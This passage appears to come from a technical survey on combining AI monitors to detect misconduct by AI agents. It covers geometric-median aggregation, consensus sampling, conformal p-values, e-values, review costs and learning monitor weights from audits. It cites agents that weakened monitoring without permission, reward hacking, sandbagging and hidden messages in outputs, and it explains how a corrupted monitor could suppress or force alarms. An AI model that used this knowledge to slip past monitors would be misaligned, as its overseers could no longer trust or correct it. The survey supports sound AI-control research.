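*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies these ideas to judges that score an answer on several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness, so each judge's report is a point in several dimensions. It replaces the mean of these points with their geometric median. To find the median, it starts at the mean, weights each point by one over its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted mean as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops moving.

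Considering several qualities together can expose a report that looks normal on each one separately. Suppose the honest judges score an answer near 2.5 out of 5 on each of two qualities, and a corrupted judge gives 0 and 5. The geometric median uses the distance across both scores together, while separate medians ignore how the scores combine. For monitors, the two dimensions could be the probability that an action is misconduct and the severity of the harm. If each monitor reported only one suspicion score, the geometric median would have no advantage over the ordinary median.

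The main theorem limits how far the geometric median can be from the true scores. Let N be the number of judges, α the average share of corrupted reports, and β a margin that the analyst chooses, with α + β below one half. With probability at least 1 − e^(−Nβ²/2), the error is at most

(1 − α − β)/√(1 − 2α − 2β) × r,

where r = σ(C₁√d + √(ln(2(1 − α)/β)/c)). Here σ measures the spread of honest errors, d is the number of qualities, and C₁ and c are constants. The first factor is 1.11 if α + β is 0.30 and 1.74 if it is 0.45, and it grows without limit as α + β approaches one half. The radius r does not shrink as the panel grows.

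This theorem is more useful for large panels than for the small ones that developers run. With five judges, the probability it guarantees is at most 46%, even if hardly any reports are corrupt. If a fifth of reports are corrupt, guaranteeing 95% takes at least 67 independent judges. Acharya and colleagues also give a version for correlated judges, in which the probability is at least 1 − 1/(β²N_eff), where N_eff is the effective number of judges. They measured an N_eff of about 1.5 for panels of three. Since β is below one half, the lower bound for these panels is negative and therefore guarantees nothing.

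The experiments are better evidence for small panels. The researchers collected scores from 13 models on three sets of answers, formed panels of three, and replaced up to half of the individual scores with bad ones. When they replaced 30% of the scores on one set with random combinations of the lowest and highest possible values, a panel of small models had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single judge had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption, but a single judge has no other judges' scores to offset its bad ones.

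The two methods differed most when 40% of scores were replaced with extreme numbers. The error was then about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. A developer could prevent most of this error by rejecting scores outside the permitted range. When the bad scores were all zeros or were the true scores reversed, the two methods performed about equally well. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher.

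Some faults also occurred that the researchers had not introduced deliberately. Their software failed to read about 0.6% of judges' answers on one set and 3.4% on another, and 33% for the smallest model. It scored each of these failures as zero. Recording them as missing reports is safer than counting them as confident judgments that the action was innocent. With only three monitors, two faults on the same action are enough to corrupt the median.

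### Abstaining when the members disagree

A developer can also decline to act when the members of a panel disagree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) develops this idea for models that generate text, code or images. Some harms, such as a secret message in a picture, may be impossible to detect by looking at the output, so the method compares how likely each model was to produce that output. An output that only one model was likely to produce is suspect.

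The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm works like this:

1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an output.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest figures divided by the mean of all k.
4. If it is rejected, return to step 1. After R rejections, abstain.

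For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. This holds because, in each round, the chance of accepting a particular output equals the mean of the s smallest probabilities the models assign it, which can't exceed the mean over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over the unsafe outputs and the R rounds gives the bound.

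Suppose two of three models are safe, each with a one-in-a-million chance of writing code with a hidden vulnerability, while the third always writes vulnerable code. Choosing a model at random produces a vulnerability a third of the time. Consensus sampling with R = 10 rounds produces one at most once in 100,000 times. If the safe models' output distributions overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, or 35% for R = 10. Reducing this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk from 10 to 44 times the safe models' risk.

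In a test on 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the unsafe source gave its own pictures a probability of 1, which made them stand out. Long texts are harder. Even safe models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, so consensus sampling would abstain most of the time.

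Consensus sampling limits how much probability the developer gives to an outcome that the safest members consider unlikely. A minimax mixture instead keeps the developer from giving too little probability to an outcome that a good monitor considers likely. The mixture can have low regret and still regularly produce unsafe outputs, as when a third of its weight is on an unsafe model. An algorithm that always abstains is useless, but it has no risk by consensus sampling's measure. A regret bound would have to include a penalty for abstaining.

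The limit is also a multiple of the safest members' risk, so it is useful only if that risk is tiny. In a talk on the same work, Adam Kalai (2025) gives the example of models that users can trick into unsafe behaviour 5% of the time, where a factor of ten makes the guarantee nearly useless.

A developer could apply the same algorithm to monitors by treating their verdicts as the outputs and sending every abstention to a human. With R = 1 and s = 1, it would clear the posted script 10% of the time, flag it 2% and abstain 88%. E's doubt alone prevents clearance in most cases. But one corrupted monitor could force abstentions on every action by always contradicting the rest. With s = 3, which assumes an honest majority, one monitor is less able to force abstentions, but the algorithm clears the script 67% of the time and abstains only 30%.

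*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that tracks how often the group accepts each model's outputs and excludes models that appear unsafe. This rule could stop a corrupted member from blocking everything, but in a panel of monitors it could also penalise specialists, as agreement-based weights do.

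## Setting an alarm threshold without examples of misconduct

The developer needs an alarm threshold to turn a combined score into a decision, and reviewers have limited time to check flagged runs. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that may have hidden objectives, aims to catch as much misconduct as possible while flagging at most a share α of innocent runs.

The minimax mixture limits regret in log loss, which is a poor guide to detection when misconduct is rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is misconduct and the developer gives every action a score of 0.001. The average log loss is 0.008, so even a perfect monitor could reduce it by only 0.008 per action, about a sixtieth of the 0.48 that the mixture guarantees for the posted script. Yet with these scores the developer can only flag every action or none. Halving every score, on the other hand, changes the log loss but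 keeps the actions in the same order, so a threshold half as high flags the same actions.

### The best rule needs both distributions

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found the best rule for a developer who knows the distribution of scores for both misconduct and innocent actions. Let p₁ be the probability of a pattern of scores if the action is misconduct, and p₀ its probability if the action is innocent. Their rule is to flag the patterns for which the likelihood ratio p₁/p₀ exceeds a constant c, chosen so that the false-alarm rate is α.

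The detection rate minus c times the false-alarm rate is the sum of p₁ − c·p₀ over the flagged patterns. The rule flags every pattern whose term is positive and none whose term is negative, so no other rule has a larger sum. A rule with the same or a lower false-alarm rate therefore can't have a higher detection rate.

*Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* builds on this result with a method for choosing which monitors to run and which outputs to intervene on within a fixed budget. In a code review setting, the method caught more than twice as much misconduct as a naive baseline. But it assumes the monitors' performance is known, so a developer without a validation set can use it only as a benchmark.

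If almost all ordinary traffic is innocent, it can be used to estimate p₀ but not p₁. Suppose that E alone gives a high score to 0.1% of innocent actions, and that all five monitors give slightly raised scores to another 0.1%. A developer who can flag only 0.1% of innocent actions has to choose which pattern to flag. The first is better if the agent's misconduct consists of leaks that only E detects, and the second is better if it consists of acts that slightly raise all five scores. The traffic is the same in both cases, so any rule for combining monitors involves a guess about p₁.

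### Ranking a score against innocent actions

A developer can still use p₀ to put the monitors on a common scale. For each monitor, the developer counts how many of n logged innocent actions scored at least as high as the new one, and computes

p = (1 + count)/(n + 1).

This is a p-value, meaning that the probability of an innocent action getting a value of t or less is at most t. The bound holds because a new innocent action is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses the method for any detector that learns only from clean data.

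In the invented records from earlier, E gave 0.90 to 50 of 1,000 innocent actions, and A gave 0.01 to all of them. For the posted script, E's 0.90 has a p-value of 51/1,001, or 0.051, and A's 0.02 has a p-value of 1/1,001, or 0.001. A's low score is therefore the more unusual one by rank, and this comparison needs no labelled misconduct. Using ranks also stops a monitor stuck at 1 from raising alarms, whereas it could ruin the minimax mixture. That monitor gives every innocent action the same score, so its p-value is always 1.

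The length of the log limits how strict the threshold can be. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so flagging at 0.1% requires at least 999 innocent actions. Even then, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed only on average over all the logs the developer might have collected, and the threshold from any one log may give a higher rate. By the formula that Bates and colleagues use, a developer who aims for 0.1% has a one in 20 chance of a true false-alarm rate above 0.30% with 1,000 logged actions, above 0.16% with 10,000 and above 0.105% with a million. These figures assume independent actions. Actions from one session resemble each other, so a real log sets the threshold less precisely than the same number of independent actions would.

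Bates and colleagues also give a correction that holds for at least 90% of possible logs. For a log of 1,000 actions, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so a developer who wants this guarantee at a threshold of 0.1% needs a log several times longer.

### Adding the signals and calibrating the total

If all the monitors have scored the same log, the developer can combine their scores for each action using any formula, such as the mean, the highest score or the minimax mixture. The developer then ranks the actions by combined score and sets the threshold at the value that only a share α of the actions exceed. This doesn't require assuming that the monitors are independent, because the logged scores already reflect any errors they share on innocent actions.

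Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, test a method of this kind. Their agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, and the aim is to detect silent failures, where the agent leaves the task undone without any error message. The detector uses three signals: how far the model's internal activations are from their usual values, how far its text is from the usual text, and whether a tool returned an error. For each signal s, it subtracts the mean over trusted successful runs, divides by the standard deviation over those runs, and adds the results with equal weight:

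D = Σ (s − mean of s)/(standard deviation of s).

The method flags a run if its D is above the chosen quantile of D among the trusted runs, so no failed run influences the weights or the threshold. The table shows the share of failures it caught in a test with 144 failures and 21 successes.

| Allowed false-alarm rate | Activations alone | Text alone | All three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 49% | 58% |
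| 10% | 56% | 63% | 63% |
| 20% | 67% | 79% | 71% |

Adding the signals together helped most at the strictest threshold, but at the loosest one the text signal did better alone. Weights tuned on labelled failures gave an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.859 for equal weights. This suggests that a developer loses little by not having labels to tune the weights, but 21 successes are too few to show a modest difference. When Naagarajan and Streif kept each successful run out of the reference used to score it, equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.813, which they consider the realistic figure.

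The evidence also concerns failures rather than misconduct. Most of these agents gave up, and a run in which an agent copies a confidential file while finishing its task might look much more like a successful one. With 21 trusted runs, the smallest possible rank p-value is 1/22, or 4.5%, far above the 0.1% that a busy company might need.

### Merging p-values under any dependence

Sometimes the monitors have no log in common, for example because they come from different teams or the developer has just replaced one of them. Each monitor still has valid p-values, but the developer doesn't know how the p-values of different monitors are related. Some rules for combining p-values stay valid whatever the relation.

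One way to combine the monitors' p-values is to multiply the smallest by the number of monitors, K, which statisticians call the Bonferroni method. If an alarm is raised when the result is α or less, an innocent action has at most an α chance of triggering it, because each monitor has at most an α/K chance of giving that action a p-value of α/K or less, and these chances add up to at most α across the K monitors.

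Another way to combine the monitors' p-values is to double their mean. The mean itself is not a valid p-value. For instance, two monitors' p-values could add up to exactly 0.02 whenever either is below 0.02. The mean would then be 0.01 for 2% of innocent actions, while a valid p-value would be that low for at most 1%. Doubling the mean is always enough to correct this. If a share ε of innocent actions have a mean p-value of at most t, each monitor's p-values average at least ε/2 over those actions, because they are lowest when spread evenly between 0 and ε. The average over all monitors is therefore also at least ε/2. It is also at most t, so ε is at most 2t.

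Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, credit the doubling result to Ludger Rüschendorf and, independently, Xiao-Li Meng. They add other rules, such as multiplying the geometric mean by e (about 2.72), and describe an older family of rules by Bernhard Rüger, which multiplies the kth smallest of K p-values by K/k. The table applies four of the rules to two actions. The first action is very unusual according to only one of the five monitors, and the second is moderately unusual according to all five.

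| Rule for five monitors | p-values 0.001, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | All five p-values 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × smallest | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 × second smallest | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| e × geometric mean | 0.32 | 0.054 |
| 2 × mean | 0.68 | 0.04 |

The smallest p-value suits misconduct that one specialised monitor detects, and the mean suits misconduct that every monitor scores as somewhat unusual. The second-smallest p-value is a compromise that suits misconduct detected by at least two monitors, and a single faulty monitor can't trigger an alarm with it.

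At strict thresholds, the mean becomes almost unusable for a panel of specialists. To flag an action at 0.1%, the five p-values must add up to no more than 0.0025, so a single p-value above that prevents the alarm. One dishonest monitor could therefore suppress every alarm by giving the misconduct an ordinary score. If the panel uses the smallest p-value instead of the mean, a dishonest monitor can suppress only the alarms that it alone would have raised.

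In simulations by Vovk and Wang, the smallest p-value had the most power when the tests were nearly independent, and the means did better when the tests were very similar. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) describes doubling the mean p-value as quite conservative, and often weaker than the Bonferroni method unless the p-values are very highly correlated. AI monitors often share errors, which somewhat favours the mean, but the choice depends on how correlated the monitors are on misconduct, and the developer has no data on that.

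All these rules sacrifice some detection to be safe under any dependence between the monitors. If the five monitors are copies, multiplying the smallest p-value by five reduces the false-alarm rate to a fifth of the rate the developer was willing to accept, which also lowers detection. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2020), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, show that some classic rules can gain power without losing validity. Still, a developer who can run every monitor over the same log should usually do that and calibrate the smallest p-value directly.

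### Averaging e-values

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the action is innocent. Large values are evidence of misconduct. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an innocent action gets an e-value of 1/α or more is at most α, so a threshold of 1,000 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 0.1%.

E-values are easy to merge because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, no matter how the monitors are related. The plain average of e-values is therefore also an e-value and needs no correction factor. *E-values* (2019) proves that essentially no other rule that treats all monitors alike does better.

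*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) gives a simple way to construct one from raw scores. The developer divides the new action's score by the average of all n + 1 scores (the n logged scores and the new one). If the developer computed this ratio for all n + 1 actions, the ratios would add up to n + 1. An innocent new action is interchangeable with the others, so its expected ratio is 1.

On the invented records, the posted script has an e-value of 16.3 from E and 2.0 from A. This reverses the order of the p-values because the ratio depends on the size of the scores, not only their rank. E's average score on innocent actions is about 0.05, so even a score of 1 from E has an e-value of only 18, far below the threshold of 1,000. The developer could instead convert p-values to e-values, for example with 1/(2√p), whose average over innocent actions is at most 1. The five p-values in the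 table's first column then have an average e-value of 3.8, which is much weaker evidence than the 0.005 from the smallest p-value.

For a single action, averaging e-values suits misconduct that one monitor scores as extremely unusual, because one very large e-value can make the whole average large. E-values are more attractive when misconduct is spread over many small steps, because the developer can multiply them across actions if each has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before. Ten successive actions with an e-value of 2 each give a product of 1,024, which is enough for an alarm at 0.1% even though no single action would stand out. However, e-values computed from a single reference log meet this condition only approximately, and a long session of unusual but innocent work could also build up a large product.

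### What the alarms cost

Suppose the agents take a million actions a day, ten of them are misconduct, and the monitors catch 80% of misconduct at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Reviewers then receive about 1,008 alarms a day, of which eight are real, so they read 126 alarms for each real case. At five minutes per alarm, reading a day's alarms takes 84 hours. The next table shows how the share of real alarms would change with the false-alarm rate if the detection rate could stay at 80%.

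| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 | 7.4% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 8 | 44% |

A stricter threshold catches less misconduct, and the developer can't tell how much less from innocent traffic. Flagging 0.01% of that traffic instead of 0.1% saves 900 reviews a day. If preventing one leak is worth 1,000 reviews, the change is worthwhile only if it misses fewer than 0.9 additional leaks a day, and the developer can only guess whether it does.

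False alarms can outnumber real ones even when misconduct is more common than this. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that, at a 10% false-alarm rate, a quarter of their detector's alarms would be real if 5% of runs fail, and 6% would be real if 1% fail. They recommend using the detector to rank runs for review. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, found that the best AI auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on the scoring of a task) and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding a capability) at a 5% false-alarm rate. Over a million transcripts, that rate would mean 50,000 false alarms. They consider such auditors very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not for catching nearly every case.

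OpenAI appears to use a much stricter threshold. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, its internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of agent runs, or fewer than one per 10,000 runs. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers before a human responds, from probes of the model's activations to an automated investigation. Layers like these reduce the human time spent on false alarms, because another model reads most of them. A developer can measure the false-alarm rate of the whole sequence on ordinary traffic, but each layer may also dismiss real misconduct, as the slower check in Anthropic's gatekeeper did.

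A developer can also limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of the share of innocent actions that cause alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the day's m p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most qk/m, and flags the actions with the k smallest p-values. On average, at most a share q of the alarms are false. Bates and colleagues prove that this remains true when all the p-values come from one reference log, even though sharing a log makes them dependent. This dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a standard test of whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many new actions as logged ones, a Fisher test designed for 5% false alarms has a rate of about 20%.

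When misconduct is rare, the procedure needs a large log of innocent actions and monitors that rank the misconduct above practically all ordinary work. For example, to flag ten of a million actions with at most 20% of the flags being false alarms on average, it needs p-values of 0.000002 or less, which require a log of at least 499,999 innocent actions.

### Misses, contaminated logs and new agents

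None of these methods limits how much misconduct a monitor misses. A monitor that outputs random numbers has valid p-values, and at a threshold of 0.1% it catches 0.1% of misconduct. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, a language model used to judge whether each run had failed flagged 99% of them, and its confidence ranked the runs slightly worse than chance. Ranking its scores against trusted runs would control the false-alarm rate but would not make it better at detecting failures.

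The log may also contain misconduct that nobody has noticed. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used AI judges to look for severe misbehaviour in real coding sessions. The judges found that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions in a public collection, but in none of 3,671 sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. If a developer treated the public collection as innocent and set the threshold at its top 0.1%, they would catch only about one bad session in 19, even if the combined score ranked every bad session above every innocent one. This contamination matters much less when the rate of misconduct is far below the false-alarm rate, as with ten bad actions in a million.

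Some signals tolerate contamination better than others. When Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs until they made up 30% of the trusted set, the text signal's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while the activation signal's hardly changed. But AUROC measures only the ranking, and contamination can severely damage a threshold even if the ranking is intact.

A new agent's innocent actions may also score differently from those in the log. Naagarajan and Streif simulated a mild change of agent by making the agent choose its words more randomly. The old reference gave an AUROC of 0.793, and a new reference built from the changed agent's successful runs restored it to 0.814. They warn that the reference does not carry over to a different agent, so each deployment needs its own.

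A developer can at least check whether the log has gone out of date. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues measure how much plausible versions of a classifier disagree on a batch of new cases, and raise an alert if the disagreement exceeds a chosen quantile of its normal values. On two of their three standard datasets, this caught about 40% of harmful changes with batches of ten cases and about 70% with batches of 50. The method does not yet work for models that classify by following a prompt, as many monitors do, but a developer could track disagreement among the monitors in a similar way.

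If a threshold set to flag 0.1% of actions flags 3% of a new agent's actions, the agent may be misbehaving or may work in an unfamiliar style. Recalibrating on the agent's own actions would bring the rate back to 0.1% either way, but if the agent is misbehaving, the new threshold would treat its misconduct as normal. Someone has to read and label a sample of the actions to find out which it is.

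## What a few audited cases buy

In an audit, a reviewer checks an action and decides whether it was misconduct. This shows which monitors were right about that action, so a developer without a validation set can adjust each monitor's weight while the agent is working.

### Updating the weights after each audit

The usual method is called exponential weights. With log loss and K monitors, it works like this:

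1. Give every monitor a starting weight, such as 1/K.
2. For each new action, report the weighted average of the monitors' scores.
3. After an audit, multiply each monitor's weight by the probability it gave to what turned out to be true.
4. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and return to step 2.

For log loss, this is Bayes' rule with the starting weights as the prior. One audit can change the weights a lot. If the five monitors start with equal weights, E's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.88 when an audit shows that posting the script was misconduct, and falls to 0.03 when the audit shows that the script was harmless.

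If reviewers audit every action, the developer's total log loss exceeds the best monitor's by at most ln K. The number the developer divides by in step 4 is the probability that the weighted average gave to the actual outcome. The product of these numbers over all actions is the average probability that the monitors gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. That average is at least 1/K times the best monitor's probability, and taking −ln of both gives the bound.

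For ten monitors, the limit is 2.3 nats in total, whether the log has 10,000 actions or ten million. The minimax mixture does not learn, so it can lose 0.48 nats on every action like the posted script, and its total loss can exceed 2.3 nats after five such actions.

The list can also include rules for combining monitors. Adding the minimax mixture, the mean, the median and the highest score to the ten monitors raises the limit only to ln 14, or about 2.6.

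### Counting errors

The method also works for any loss between 0 and 1, such as counting each wrong flag or wrong clearance as one error. The developer picks a monitor at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follows its verdict. After the audit, the developer multiplies each monitor's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, give the classical bound on expected regret over T actions:

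(ln K)/η + Tη/8.

The proof uses the sum of the unnormalized weights, which starts at 1. If the best monitor makes L\* errors, the final sum is at least e^(−ηL\*)/K. By Hoeffding's lemma, each action multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the developer's chance of error on that action. Comparing the lower and upper limits on the final sum gives the bound.

The best learning rate is η = √(8 ln K/T), which makes the bound √(T ln K/2). For ten monitors and 10,000 actions, η is 0.043, so each error reduces a monitor's weight by about 4%, and the expected number of errors is at most 107 more than the best single monitor makes. The bound holds for any sequence of actions fixed in advance, although an agent that responds to the audits raises further problems. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) credits Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire with proving that no method can improve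 on the √(T ln K) growth rate in the worst case.

Easier cases have much lower limits. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) starts with the case where one monitor never errs. The developer follows the majority of the monitors that have not yet made a mistake. Each time the developer is wrong, at least half of those monitors drop out, so with ten monitors the developer makes at most three errors.

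A limit of 107 extra errors is useless when misconduct is rare. If ten of the 10,000 actions are misconduct, a rule that never flags anything makes only ten errors. Log loss is more informative here, because assigning every action a 0.001 probability of misconduct gives a total log loss of about 79, far above the limit of 2.3.

### Auditing at random

Reviewers rarely have time to audit everything. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, studied learning from a limited number of labels. Suppose reviewers audit each action with probability m/T, or about m actions in total, and the developer updates the weights only after audits. The standard bound on the expected number of extra errors is

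T√(2 ln K/m).

A short argument gives half this bound. Reviewers pick actions at random, so the audited actions account on average for m/T of the total regret. The regret on about m audited actions is at most √(m ln K/2), and multiplying by T/m bounds the total regret by T√(ln K/(2m)). The same argument limits the extra log loss to (T/m) ln K.

The table shows the limits for ten monitors and 10,000 actions.

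| Audits | Extra errors, standard bound | Standard bound per action | Extra errors, tighter bound | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,150 | 0.215 | 1,070 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 680 | 0.068 | 340 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 215 | 0.021 | 107 | 2.3 |

If the best monitor misjudges 5% of actions, the standard bound allows the developer to misjudge up to 26% with 100 audits and 12% with 1,000. Halving the extra errors it allows takes four times as many audits, and Castro and colleagues cite a proof that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Halving the log loss bound takes only twice as many audits.

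Reviewers who audit an action before it takes effect can also correct the decision. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) shows that these corrections help once there are enough audits. With 2,000 audits, its bound for ten monitors is about 115 extra errors, compared with 240 from the tighter bound above.

### Auditing disagreements

When all the monitors give the same verdict on an action, auditing it can't show which of them is better. If they disagree on only 200 of the 10,000 actions, auditing those 200 reduces the limit on extra errors from 107 to about 15, because following the monitors when they all agree adds no regret.

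If there are too many disagreements to audit them all, Castro and colleagues give a rule for choosing among them. Let x be the total weight of the monitors that flag the action. Reviewers audit with probability

4x(1 − x) + η/3,

or always if this exceeds 1, and the developer divides each audited loss by that probability before updating. With η at 0.043, reviewers audit 65% of actions where a fifth of the weight disagrees with the rest, but only 5% where a hundredth does. The bound is the same as if they audited everything. In simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 predictions, the rule had slightly higher regret than full labelling and used far fewer labels.

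These savings apply only to regret. A reviewer who audits only disagreements will never find a leak that every monitor misses.

### Auditing only flagged actions

Reviewers often audit only the actions that the monitors flag, which biases the audit record. Take the earlier example of a million actions a day, ten of them misconduct, where the monitors catch eight and raise 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers who read only the 1,008 alarms find eight acts of misconduct, all of which the monitors caught, so the measured detection rate is 100% although the true rate is 80%.

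The bias can also keep bad weights in place. With equal weights, the posted script has a combined score of 0.204. If reviewers audit only actions that score above 0.50, they never check the script, so E gets no credit for being right about this or any similar leak.

Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner sees the true label only after predicting 1, which here means raising an alarm. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner records a star, meaning "unknown", after predicting 0. A developer should likewise record unflagged actions as unknown, because logging them all as innocent would penalise any monitor that correctly objected to one.

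The problem is solvable in theory, since the smallest worst-case regret still grows only as √T, according to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021). But the learner has to raise some extra alarms just to see the labels, and reviewers have to spend time on them.

For the developer, this means auditing some unflagged actions with known probabilities. If reviewers check half the actions that only one monitor flags and one in 1,000 of the actions that none flags, the developer counts each miss in the first group twice and each miss in the second 1,000 times. The estimated number of misses is right on average but can vary widely. If the monitors miss two acts a day among 999,000 unflagged actions, a random audit of 1,000 has about a 0.2% chance of finding either one. Reviewers should therefore use most of their extra audits on actions that at least one monitor found suspicious, and keep a few for the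 rest.

### When the best monitor changes

If the developer replaces the agent, the monitor that was best for the old one may be poor for the new one, and exponential weights can be slow to adjust. Suppose monitors A and B start with equal weights, and A's log loss is lower than B's by 0.01 per action over 5,000 audited actions. B's weight is then e^(−50) times A's. If B is better by the same margin on the new agent, it takes another 5,000 audits for their weights to be equal again.

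The usual remedy is fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in the 1990s. After each update, the developer takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among the monitors:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α/K.

With ten monitors and α = 1/10,000, no weight falls below 1/100,000, so B catches up after at most about 1,150 audits. Fixed share also lets a monitor regain weight after scoring one act of misconduct at 0, which would otherwise leave its weight at zero permanently.

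If reviewers audit all 10,000 actions and the best monitor changes once, the total log loss with this α is at most about 15 nats more than the loss from using the best monitor before the change and the new best one after it. This limit is much higher than 2.3, mainly because the developer does not know when the change will happen. If the developer replaces the agent and knows when, it can reset the weights to equal at that moment, which lowers the limit to 2 ln 10, or about 4.6. Fixed share is more useful for unannounced changes, such as a new kind of task.

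A full reset discards evidence that may still apply. If the developer instead averages the old weights with equal ones, this adds at most 0.69 to the log loss if the same monitor stays best, and at most 3.0 if another of the ten becomes the best. *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) describes fixed share as mixing the current weights with any fixed set of weights, so the developer could replace the equal weights with ones that favour monitors that have worked well on similar agents.

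### When the auditor is wrong

If the auditor mislabels every kind of action at the same rate e, independently of the monitors, the errors slow learning but do not change which monitor looks best on average. Each monitor's measured error rate is e plus (1 − 2e) times its true error rate, so differences between monitors are multiplied by 1 − 2e. An auditor who is wrong 10% of the time raises the bound on extra errors by 25%, and the developer needs about 56% more audits to restore the original bound.

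When misconduct is rare, even a small rate of labelling errors can ruin estimates of a monitor's detection rate. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are misconduct and the auditor mislabels 1% of them all. The auditor then labels about 110 actions as misconduct, of which about 100 are innocent. A monitor that flags 90% of misconduct and 5% of innocent actions would have a measured detection rate of 13%. A second reviewer who rechecks those 110 labels would remove nearly all the false ones if the two reviewers' errors are independent.

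Auditors who share the monitors' errors are a worse problem, because more audits don't help. An auditor who sees the monitors' scores first, or who accepts the agent's explanation, may repeat a monitor's mistake and so favour that monitor. Auditors may also be biased towards approval, as Anthropic's paid testers were, and their labels would then favour monitors that flag nothing. Auditors should therefore judge each action without seeing the scores, and should have more time than a user asked to approve a command.

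### Capacity weights or equal weights to start

If a monitor starts with weight w, the combination's log loss can exceed that monitor's by at most ln(1/w). Equal weights on the five monitors make this limit 1.61 for each. The capacity-achieving weights for the posted script lower it to 0.75 for E, but C and D start at zero and the updates can never raise them, so there is no limit if either turns out to be the best monitor. Weights that suit a single action are therefore a bad starting point for learning over many actions.

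The capacity-achieving weights for a whole log are a better choice, and they are often close to equal. If the monitors differ enough that we could tell from a long record of outcomes which one was right, the mutual information is nearly the entropy of the weights, which equal weights maximise. The main exception is when some monitors are copies of each other. If six of ten monitors are copies, equal weights give the copies a limit of 0.51 and each of the other four a limit of 2.30. Capacity-achieving weights give the six copies together the same weight as one other monitor, which makes every limit 1.61.

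These differences matter mostly before the first few audits. Starting from the capacity weights for the posted script instead of equal weights multiplies E's odds against the four low-scoring monitors by 3.6. One audit of the script multiplies E's odds against A by 45 if the script was misconduct, or divides them by about 10 if it was innocent.

A developer can get the benefits of both by treating the minimax mixture as another monitor and recomputing it for each action. Suppose the mixture starts with half the weight and ten monitors share the rest equally. If reviewers audit everything, the developer's total log loss is at most 0.69 above the minimax mixture's and at most 3.0 above the best monitor's. This seems better than choosing one set of starting weights, because the developer has some protection before any audits and can still learn from them.

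### Evidence on small label budgets

Two studies from 2026 test ways to use a limited number of labels on panels of AI judges that choose the better of two answers. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) compares keeping every judge with keeping only the most accurate ones. Li estimates each judge's accuracy from labels, combines the votes as if the judges were independent, and corrects the combined probability with a curve fitted to the labels. The table gives the log loss on two sets of questions.

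| Questions | All judges, uncorrected | Top five, uncorrected | All judges, corrected | Top five, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, 38 judges | 1.224 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench, 104 judges | 0.411 | 0.214 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

On RewardBench, the full panel reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five judges needed more than 300. Li concludes that developers should keep weak judges and use the labels for the correction. This is sound in principle, because extra judges can't raise the expected loss if the developer knows how each judge errs.

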